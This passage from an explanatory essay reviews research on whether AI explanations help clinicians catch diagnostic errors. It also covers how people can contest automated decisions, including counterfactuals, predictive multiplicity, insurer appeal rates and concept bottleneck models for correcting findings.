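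| Output | Model's own accuracy | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, judged by the first | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone, so most of the gain must have come from cases where the model was right. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the radiologists were more willing to follow it. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, although this comparison leaves out cases where it may have helped most. There is also little evidence on error-catching, because the model was wrong in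 only four of the 20 cases with reasoning and five with the diagnosis alone.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis isn't necessarily relying on it too much, since the doctor could have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure overreliance. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it ran in the background without showing the doctors anything.

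With the assistant visible, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their final one to three in 74.6 per cent of consultations, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. But when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent when they could not see it. Only this 17-point difference could be due to the display. It was not statistically significant, but it fits the pattern of the persuasive explanation, with higher average accuracy and fewer errors caught. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the suggestions. The paper also lists the assistant's manufacturer as one of its affiliations.

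Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but doctors would not necessarily catch the ones that remain. They may find it harder to stay alert for rare errors.

### Marks on an X-ray

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model's errors. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each saw two written cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heatmaps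 on the chest X-rays showing which areas had influenced the model.

Without AI, participants were 73.0 per cent accurate. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2.3 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Their true effect could range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even that gain would not offset the 11.3 points lost with the biased model.

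The heatmaps contained clear clues. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an X-ray on which this model's heatmap highlighted the bones instead of the lungs. Bone density indicates age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. To use the clue, they would have had to realise that highlighting on the bones was a reason to distrust the prediction.

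Wrong advice can be harder to reject when the explanation marks a plausible part of the image. In a 2024 experiment, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right about six and wrong about two. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the boxes were 92.8 per cent accurate, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw the typical image. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6 per cent with the boxes and 26.1 per cent with the typical image, a difference that was not statistically significant.

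Overall accuracy was about five points higher with the boxes, but the boxes did not measurably help physicians catch errors. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations. Radiologists had prepared the boxes by hand, so the results show how people respond to convincing boxes, not whether a real model's explanations would be faithful.

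*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5 per cent, and this further increase was not significant.

### Treatment doses

Explanations might matter more in treatment, where doctors often have no single correct answer to recognise. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023). Depending on the patient, each doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation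 with a list of the inputs that most influenced it.

The recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85. The explanation also made no significant difference to the dose of the other drug. Some doctors commented that the inputs listed in the explanation seemed physiologically implausible, so they may have disregarded them. The experiment measured how much the AI influenced prescriptions, but not whether the prescriptions improved.

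However, doctors do not always ignore the content of an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for hospital patients, first alone, then with a recommended dose, and then with an explanation added. In 40 cases with ordinary explanations, their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

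For ten other cases, the researchers left the recommended doses unchanged but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanations so that they attached the wrong effects to the patient's data. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, the AI then helped less and sometimes hurt, especially for junior clinicians. A bad explanation can therefore undermine good advice. Because the score combines two measures, it does not show how much worse the clinicians' doses became. The experiment also did not test whether a good explanation would help clinicians catch a wrong dose.

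The ordinary explanations had a different weakness, because adjustments to them could remove evidence that the model relied on something medically absurd. The method behind them resembles Shapley values but also reports how pairs of inputs interact. After three experts reviewed its output, the engineers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. The overlap between the experts' most important factors and the ten listed by the method rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model that recommended the dose.

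Other trials have found benefits. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, identified 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, which comes close to testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Some studies that report a benefit did not test this at all. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

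### What clinicians ask for

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care units. The clinicians wanted brief explanations that they could open when needed and that pointed to something they could act on. For example, they preferred the trend in a patient's breathing rate to the length of the hospital stay, which they already knew was a risk factor. They also wanted the patient's history and some indication of certainty, "not just a score", as one doctor put it. They expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, and explanations to be more useful for difficult diagnoses than for routine decisions such as allocating beds.

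The interviewers also showed participants conflicting explanations of the same alert. Participants were not very concerned, so long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. This is a sensible response to a correct alert, but every alert in these scenarios was correct, so the interviews do not show how participants would have reacted to a false one.

Participants trusted explanations that matched their own reasoning, which could make errors harder to catch. An explanation that mentions fever and low oxygen will reassure a clinician who already suspects pneumonia, even if the model used neither finding.

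Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten Italian clinicians to rate three kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. SHAP was the most popular, apparently because its display was simple. Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP display and more than 30 on a decision tree.

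The ten clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every right prediction, they must also have accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of these cases may have been borderline. The study also had no comparison without explanations, so it cannot show that SHAP caused the agreement.

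Clinicians' opinions of an explanation, like drivers', are a poor guide to its effect. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues found all three kinds of output about equally helpful, although they followed wrong diagnoses much more often with some kinds than with others. Designers can learn from interviews what clinicians have time to read, but they need a trial with wrong outputs to learn what helps clinicians catch errors.

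### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people perform better than they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Many explanations fail because they describe how the model reached its answer, which usually isn't enough for a person to judge whether the answer is right and so whether to rely on it. An explanation also has to make checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch, or people under pressure will skip the check.

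Finding a route through a maze may take several minutes, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. Few medical explanations make an answer this easy to check. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and gives low oxygen as the reason, a clinician can confirm that the patient's oxygen is low, but heart failure also lowers oxygen. Deciding between the two conditions takes the same knowledge and nearly the same work as making the diagnosis without the model.

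Some parts of an output are easier to check than others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* is a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread. Explanations that marked individual lesions let radiologists check whether each lesion was real, but not how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. A hospital could therefore expect such marks to help clinicians catch false lesions, but not a wrong rule for combining lesions.

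*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. People therefore most need protection from errors in the cases they find hardest to check. Detail can increase this deference if people take it as evidence of quality. Greengrass points out that a written rationale is another output the clinician needs to verify, so a longer one may add work without adding assurance.

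An explanation can be useful without proving an answer right or wrong. A heatmap centred on the bones shows that the model is using an unsuitable clue, and a clinician could reasonably disregard its prediction for that reason. But this works only if the explanation is faithful and the clinician recognises the clue, which many participants in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues evidently did not. The prediction may also still be correct, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. An engineer comparing hundreds of heatmaps is more likely to notice the pattern than a clinician looking at one.

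### Whether the clinician improves on the model

The difficulty also arises outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments (370 separate results, according to MIT Sloan) that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better at creating content and in tasks where people outperformed the AI.

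The formula for accuracy shows why people can easily make a good model worse. A clinician improves on the model only by catching more wrong outputs than the number of right outputs they reject:

(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − r)

If the model is right about 95 patients in 100, there are only five errors to catch. A clinician who caught all five would still make matters worse if they also rejected six correct outputs. The clinicians in the table who had no explanation caught 60 per cent of errors and rejected 15 per cent of correct outputs. At the same rates with this better model, they would prevent three errors and introduce about 14.

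Clinicians may also gain little because they don't make full use of the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored a median of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those using ordinary resources, and the difference was not significant. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

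These averages do not show that clinicians are unnecessary. The experiments usually gave every case equal weight, but missing one case of pneumonia may do more harm than treating several patients needlessly. A clinician can also examine the patient, which the software in these experiments could not do. Still, having a person review every output does not guarantee better decisions, and hospitals would need to measure c and r for their own staff to know whether review improves them.

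### Deciding before seeing the output

One remedy is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before the system reveals its answer. They can then compare the two and take a second look at cases where they differ. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, along with making people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. In their experiment with 199 people, who were not making medical decisions, these measures reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing explanations alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

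Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice seems to matter, because looking at the case first is not enough. The 220 physicians who read chest X-rays had to open each image before they saw the advice, but they did not have to record a diagnosis. They could then accept, edit or reject the AI's finding. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their diagnoses were correct.

Deciding first may also make clinicians less willing to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming their first ideas, but helped little afterwards. In the formula, c may rise while r falls. Deciding first also cannot reveal an error that the clinician and the model share. The Spanish doctors' own judgments matched more than a third of the wrong suggestions, which they had never seen, so in those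 cases they would have had no disagreement to alert them.

Alerts pose a practical problem because they appear before the clinician has thought about the patient. The hospital could set the system to show only that the patient needs a review, and to reveal "pneumonia" after the clinician has entered a diagnosis. There may not be time for this if the patient is deteriorating quickly. It would be easier to require clinicians to enter a diagnosis first only for decisions that are uncertain or hard to reverse.

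### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

In 2023, Miller proposed a more radical change called evaluative AI. Clinicians would choose which diagnoses to consider, including their own, and the system would show the evidence for and against each instead of recommending one and defending it. Greengrass similarly says a useful explanation should distinguish between alternatives, show what supports or weakens each, and reveal what information is missing.

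One way to measure the evidence is to compare how often a finding occurs with and without the disease:

strength = P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

Suppose 60 per cent of patients with pneumonia have a fever, and 20 per cent of similar patients without pneumonia do. A fever then triples the odds of pneumonia. If 10 per cent of patients with pneumonia have swollen ankles, and 40 per cent of those without it do, swollen ankles divide the odds by four. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, together they multiply the odds by 0.75, so they nearly cancel out. A clinician shown a score of 0.80 with fever as its main reason would not see that conflict. Showing both findings would give the clinician grounds to consider heart failure.

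Le and colleagues (2024) tested this approach outside medicine, using evidence weights based on the same ratio. People shown these weights made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given a recommendation, but they benefited slightly less when the AI was right.

The poor results for lists of five diagnoses in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues are not clear evidence against evaluative AI, because those lists ranked the diagnoses by likelihood, and so still recommended an answer, and gave only a short justification for each. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for a diagnosis that is missing from it. Miller's proposal avoids this only if clinicians add their own candidates. A designer who gives them a ranked list to save time would bring the problem back.

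## Contesting: what shows that a particular decision is wrong

A patient who believes the pneumonia alert is mistaken needs evidence that it was wrong to get the hospital to withdraw it. Huang and Grote consider a past decision contestable if the person it concerns has information that gives them grounds to demand its withdrawal. Recourse is of little use to this patient because it treats the decision as correct and offers advice on getting a lower score next time.

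Advising a person and supporting their complaint usually require different information. Advice has to concern something the person can change, such as their savings, while the best ground for a complaint is often a fixed trait that should not have counted, such as their race or age. A lender gains customers by telling applicants how to qualify, but it may face a lawsuit if it helps them find its mistakes, and the applicant is the one who has to find them. Huang and Grote therefore include any information that helps, such as how uncertain the model's output was, even if it does not explain that output.

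Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They require only the triggering standard to be met for a decision to count as contestable.

Their account covers fully automated decisions. If a clinician made the decision with the model's help, the patient also needs to know how the clinician used the score, because the clinician can compensate for a bad score or misuse a good one.

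### Three cases

Several employers rejected Kyle Behm after he took a personality test. To contest a rejection, he would first need to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If not, the test did not cause the rejection. He would then have to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the result and that the disorder did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual but have no case because they lacked such reports.

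Some counterfactuals need less support. "You would have got an interview if you had been white" could be enough by itself to show that the decision was wrong, because the employer may not use race. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant may rely on it even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have reversed the decision. A program that searches for the smallest change might report only the year of experience.

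Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so the pattern is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The explanation therefore shows him that the model relied on a pattern that does not fit him. Even if the model is right about 95 per cent of patients,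 he has a reason to think he is among the other 5 per cent. He can only recognise this if he knows enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition.

This should be enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the prediction. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia, so Yaojun may have a high risk of fatigue for a reason the model did not use.

Counterfactuals help least in the case of Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio was wrong, because most would not mention that ratio. But once she has found the error in the bank's record, her evidence is the strongest of the three, because the bank can rerun the application with the correct figure and see whether the decision changes.

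### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal account of what the person contesting a decision has to show. They compare the actual decision with two standards:

- normatively correct decision: d* = y
- epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise
- actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

In the pneumonia case, y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and a decision of 1 means an alert. The patient's true findings are x, the true probability of pneumonia given those findings is p(x), and the threshold is τ. The hospital has only the model's estimate, p̂, and the recorded findings, x̃.

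Suppose a model gives patients with certain findings a pneumonia score of 0.80, and the threshold for an alert is 0.50. If 60 out of 100 such patients have pneumonia, the alert is epistemically correct for all 100 because the findings justify it, but normatively wrong for the 40 who are healthy. If only 40 of the 100 have pneumonia, the alert is epistemically wrong for everyone, including the 40 who are ill.

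Both standards are the decision-maker's own. A patient who thinks a threshold of 0.50 is too low, or a student who thinks schools should allow AI in exams, objects to the standard itself, an ethical complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, where a hospital can't easily refuse to apply standards it has already adopted.

### Errors somewhere nearby

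People often judge explanations by rules of thumb. For example, they expect someone almost identical to them to get the same decision, and a higher income to help. Freiesleben and colleagues examined what follows when an explanation conflicts with such a rule, generously assuming that the rule is correct.

In one example, a model trained on 1,000 German credit records refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. (The model was poor. It was right in about 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.) The applicant could fairly object that borrowing an extra 38 does not make anyone a better risk. But this proves only that the model was wrong about one of the two requests. Perhaps it should have approved the smaller loan or refused the larger one.

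LIME, which estimates whether each input raises or lowers the score near a particular case, supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same applicant, it estimated that asking for more money raised the score. If this estimate matches the model closely enough and the rule of thumb is correct, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, but all its decisions there may still be right. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying a loan is 0.40 and the model estimates 0.10. With slightly more savings, the true chance would rise to 0.45 but the estimate would fall to 0.05. The model is wrong about the direction in which savings change the chance of repayment, but with a threshold of 0.50 it is right to refuse the loan in both cases.

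An anchor is a rule that lists conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision on cases similar to the one being explained. A second model trained on the German data classed all 83 past cases that met one anchor's conditions as bad risks. Ten of them also met a human rule for approving a loan. If the human rule is correct, the model was wrong about those ten, but an applicant who meets only the anchor's conditions cannot be sure whether their own refusal was wrong. An applicant who also meets the human rule has a better case but must defend that rule, and many such rules have exceptions. For example, a very high salary may seem a sufficient reason to approve a loan until the bank learns of the applicant's debts.

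Almost every model makes some errors, so evidence of an error in a similar case is a reason to look further, not to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence: predictive multiplicity, incorrect inputs and overruling evidence.

### Equally good models that disagree

Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. It arises because developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random starting point.

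Suppose the hospital's developers train 100 models by the same procedure, varying only such choices, and all of them perform well enough to use. For our patient, 65 of them raise an alert and 35 do not. The correct decision, given the patient's findings, must be one or the other. If an alert is correct, 35 models are wrong, and if no alert is correct, 65 are wrong. So at least 35 of the 100 are wrong about this patient, whichever decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues express this as a lower bound:

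P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{ P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0) }

Here the estimate of the bound is the smaller of 0.65 and 0.35, which is 0.35.

The probability in the formula is over random choices of model. It describes how often the training procedure would produce a model that gets this patient wrong, so it does not show that the patient's alert has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. The hospital has already chosen its model, and that model's alert is either correct or not. To estimate the chance that it is wrong, one would also need to know how likely it was, before anyone looked at the models, that the findings justified an alert. The bound would still be 0.35 if the hospital had chosen one of the 35 models that raise no alert, although that decision would go against the majority.

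The bound also doesn't measure errors that all the models share. If all 100 models raised an alert, the bound would be zero, but the models could all be wrong because they were trained on the same faulty data. The bound assumes that the patient's findings are recorded correctly, so it can't reveal a mistyped oxygen level either.

Using too few models makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose half the models the procedure produces raise an alert for this patient, so the true bound is 0.50. If the developers train only two, the estimate will be 0 half the time, when the two agree, and 0.50 the other half, when they disagree, so it will average 0.25.

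A reviewer should also ask how far apart the scores are. If they all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, the patient is a borderline case. If some are 0.10 and others 0.90, the data do not settle how to treat someone with these findings. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how much the models disagreed about them. They add that developers should draw the models at random, without regard to the person's data. Otherwise a lender could look for models that supported its refusal.

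Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, but it seems better suited to triggering a review. Reversing the alert because 35 models disagreed with it would mean following the minority, and the bound does not show that the minority is right.

### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

A wrong input can justify reversal more directly. The person has to prove the correct value and show that the model would have decided differently with it. If the patient's oxygen was normal, the invented two-sign model gives a risk of 0.30 instead of 0.80, and the alert disappears. The hospital could resist only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. But if the alert threshold were 0.25, correcting the record would not change the decision.

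Overruling evidence is information that the model never received and that would change the decision. A student whose work is flagged by software as cheating can produce handwritten notes, early drafts or a document's version history. The flag may have been reasonable given the information the software had, but that no longer matters once a teacher has seen the drafts. Yaojun's thalassaemia could be overruling evidence if the model did not take it into account, though a doctor would have to judge whether it counts for or against the decision.

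The argument for admitting such evidence is that people should base decisions on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues support this argument with a theorem that adding evidence does not increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the probabilities are as accurate as the evidence allows. Their proof works when the threshold is 0.50, but at other thresholds the number of errors can rise even though the decisions improve.

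Suppose missing pneumonia is four times as bad as treating it needlessly, so the hospital sets the alert threshold at 0.20. The model gives 100 patients the same score of 0.19, so it raises no alerts and misses 19 cases. A new blood test then shows that 50 of the patients can't have pneumonia, which raises the risk for the other 50 to 0.38. Those 50 now get alerts, 31 of them needlessly. Errors have risen from 19 to 31, but total harm has fallen from 76 units to 31. The case for considering new evidence therefore holds if we count harm instead of errors.

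In practice, nobody has a model that can process whatever evidence a person might bring, so the person has to explain to the decision-maker why the evidence matters, and the two negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both want the correct decision, as when a bank wants to lend to an applicant who would repay. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict, as they may when an insurer saves money by wrongly refusing to pay for treatment.

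### What a patient needs to know

A patient may have grounds to contest a diagnosis even without proof that it is wrong. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to contest four aspects of a diagnosis made with AI, and list thirteen pieces of information that patients need to do so.

| Aspect | Information the patient needs |
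|---|---|
| Use of data | The types of personal data used, and their sources |
| Bias | The training data, who labelled them, and what tests for bias the system has had |
| Performance | How accurate the system is and how testers measured this, the key inputs, the alternative diagnoses and their probabilities, and what would lead to reconsideration |
| Division of labour | What the system did, what the clinicians did, and who is legally responsible |

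They base these demands on patients' rights to privacy and to protection from discrimination and harm. Most patients will never ask for any of this, so the hospital only has to have it ready. But it must always tell patients when a clinician has used advice from an AI system, because otherwise they would not know to ask.

Much of the list concerns the system as a whole. A patient who learns that developers trained the model in another country has a reason to ask for a review, but no evidence about their own lungs. Ploug and Holm recognise this problem for performance figures, so they add the key inputs and the alternative diagnoses. Under data use, however, the list includes the types and sources of data but not the recorded values, so a patient could learn that the model used an oxygen reading from the hospital record without learning that the reading was 79 per cent.

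Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, doubt that explaining how a model works will often help. They list questions that patients might reasonably ask, including what alternatives the doctor considered, why the doctor followed the system's advice and whether anyone involved has a conflict of interest. A list of influential inputs answers none of these questions, though it can still reveal an error by chance. For example, if the doctor mentions that a certain test is important to the model, a patient who never had that test will know that something is wrong. Ploug and Holm think that patients may in some cases be entitled to a second opinion, which could settle the matter without any explanation of the model.

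### Queries, helpers and reviewers

No single counterfactual suits every complaint, which is one reason Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own what-if cases. Behm could have asked what would have happened if his test result had been better, and then if he had been of a different race.

The limit on queries is necessary because the answers can reveal the model, and sometimes private information about the people in its training data. A model that adds 20 weighted inputs to a starting value has 21 unknown numbers, and someone who saw its exact scores could calculate them all from 21 well-chosen queries. A limit of ten would prevent this unless several applicants pooled their answers, but ten queries would not cover the 31 combinations of five characteristics. Huang and Grote suggest weighing privacy against the stakes in each setting. They also warn that people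 who learn how a model works can game it, and that those who are already privileged are best placed to do so.

People contesting a decision also need to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows their own habits better than anyone else but not which habit matters. A case worker could ask the right questions, as a good doctor does. Behm might not have realised that his disorder had anything to do with a personality test, but a case worker who had seen similar complaints could have suggested that query first. Help from a case worker would cost far more than generating a counterfactual automatically, and Huang and Grote do not say how much expense is reasonable.

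Interviews with decision subjects also suggest that people rarely contest a decision alone. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, asked people about a system that identifies illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest depended on their dealings with others, including front-line officials and third parties. In a separate crowdsourced experiment, explanations and a way to appeal both made decisions seem fairer, while human oversight had no demonstrable effect, though a later study found that human involvement also made decisions seem fairer. These results concern perceptions, however, and people might consider an appeals process fair even if it almost never corrects a mistake.

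*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) identifies five barriers to contesting a decision. People may not know the reasons for it, may lack evidence to test those reasons, may have nowhere to appeal, may face a reviewer with no clear standards, or may win without getting the error corrected. An explanation removes only the first barrier. To address the lack of evidence, Stewart proposes queries similar to Huang and Grote's, which licensed representatives would run in high-risk fields.

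Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions, 120 of which had ended. People won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had obtained none. As Stewart acknowledges, this does not show that access to evidence caused the wins. People with strong cases and good lawyers are more likely both to get evidence and to win. The coding may also have widened the gap, because Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is already a sign of a strong case. In all six disputes with online platforms, people lost despite having full access to evidence, because US law shields platforms from liability.

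Finally, someone has to be able to change the decision. In a recent report discussed in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the UK Parliament's human rights committee calls for reviewers to be well informed and independent enough not to let the system's output shape their view. Crick, a UK government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. A reviewer who sees the score of 0.80 before the patient's evidence may not be independent, for the same reason that clinicians follow wrong advice. The hospital could ask the reviewer to record a view of the evidence before seeing the score.

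### What an appeals record can show

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across three insurance markets. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 figures for five large insurers, which found that patients who appealed won about half the time, and in some plans nine times out of ten.

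These figures do not separate denials by software from denials by people, so the reversal rate for 2025 can't show how often automated decisions are wrong or whether software made more mistakes than staff did. Medicare, the public programme that mainly insures older Americans, is already testing AI for approving several services in advance, and Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients have found the trial "horrendous".

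A reversal rate of one half doesn't mean that half of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 50 win. Even if the reviewers were right every time, nobody has re-examined the other 900 denials, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 50 to 950. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below one half, but many people with good cases may give up. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) describes a survey in which most patients who faced a delay or denial abandoned the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won.

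A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the original decision was wrong when it was made. If the doctor sent in a missing scan with the appeal, the denial may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had at the time. A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it could result from accurate decisions or from reviewers who seldom disagree with the software. To estimate how many denials are wrong, an insurer would have to give independent reviewers a random sample of all its denials, including those nobody appealed, without telling them what the software had decided.

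## Correcting the system through its explanation

If the patient wins the appeal, the hospital withdraws the pneumonia alert, but the cause of the error may remain. The repair depends on where the error arose, and each kind of repair needs a different explanation.

| What was wrong | Repair | What the explanation must expose |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in the record | Enter the right value and run the model again | Every value the model received, and where it came from |
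| A judgement the model made on the way to its output | Overrule that judgement and let the model recompute the output | The intermediate judgements that the output depends on |
| A pattern the model learned | Retrain or redesign the model | What the model relied on, and which other cases share it |

The first and simplest repair is to correct a wrong input. Once someone has noticed that the oxygen level should be 97 per cent instead of 79, staff can change it and rerun the model. They should also find out where the value came from, because if a monitor was faulty, it will have put wrong values in other patients' records.

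The second repair is impossible with most models that read images, because they turn pixels into a diagnosis without any intermediate step that a radiologist could recognise and overrule.

### Changing one finding

Concept bottleneck models add such a step. The first stage maps the image to a short list of named findings, and the second maps the findings to the diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. They write the model as:

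ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, g is the first stage, ĉ is the list of findings, f is the second stage and ŷ is the diagnosis.

Suppose a chest X-ray model looks for two findings: consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air, and fluid around the lung. Its second stage is:

risk of pneumonia = 0.10 + 0.70 × consolidation + 0.20 × fluid around the lung

For our patient, the first stage gives 0.90 for consolidation and 0.35 for fluid around the lung. The risk is therefore 0.10 + 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.80. A radiologist sees that the supposed consolidation is the shadow of a shoulder blade and sets that finding to 0. The risk drops to 0.17, below the threshold of 0.50, so the alert disappears. If she had instead set the fluid to 0, the risk would have been 0.73 and the alert would have stayed.

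Some models display findings next to a diagnosis but compute both directly from the image, so changing a finding does not change the diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays, where it used ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a level to about 0.3. The researchers simulated these corrections by copying in the recorded value of each finding rather than asking a radiologist, so every correction was right by definition.

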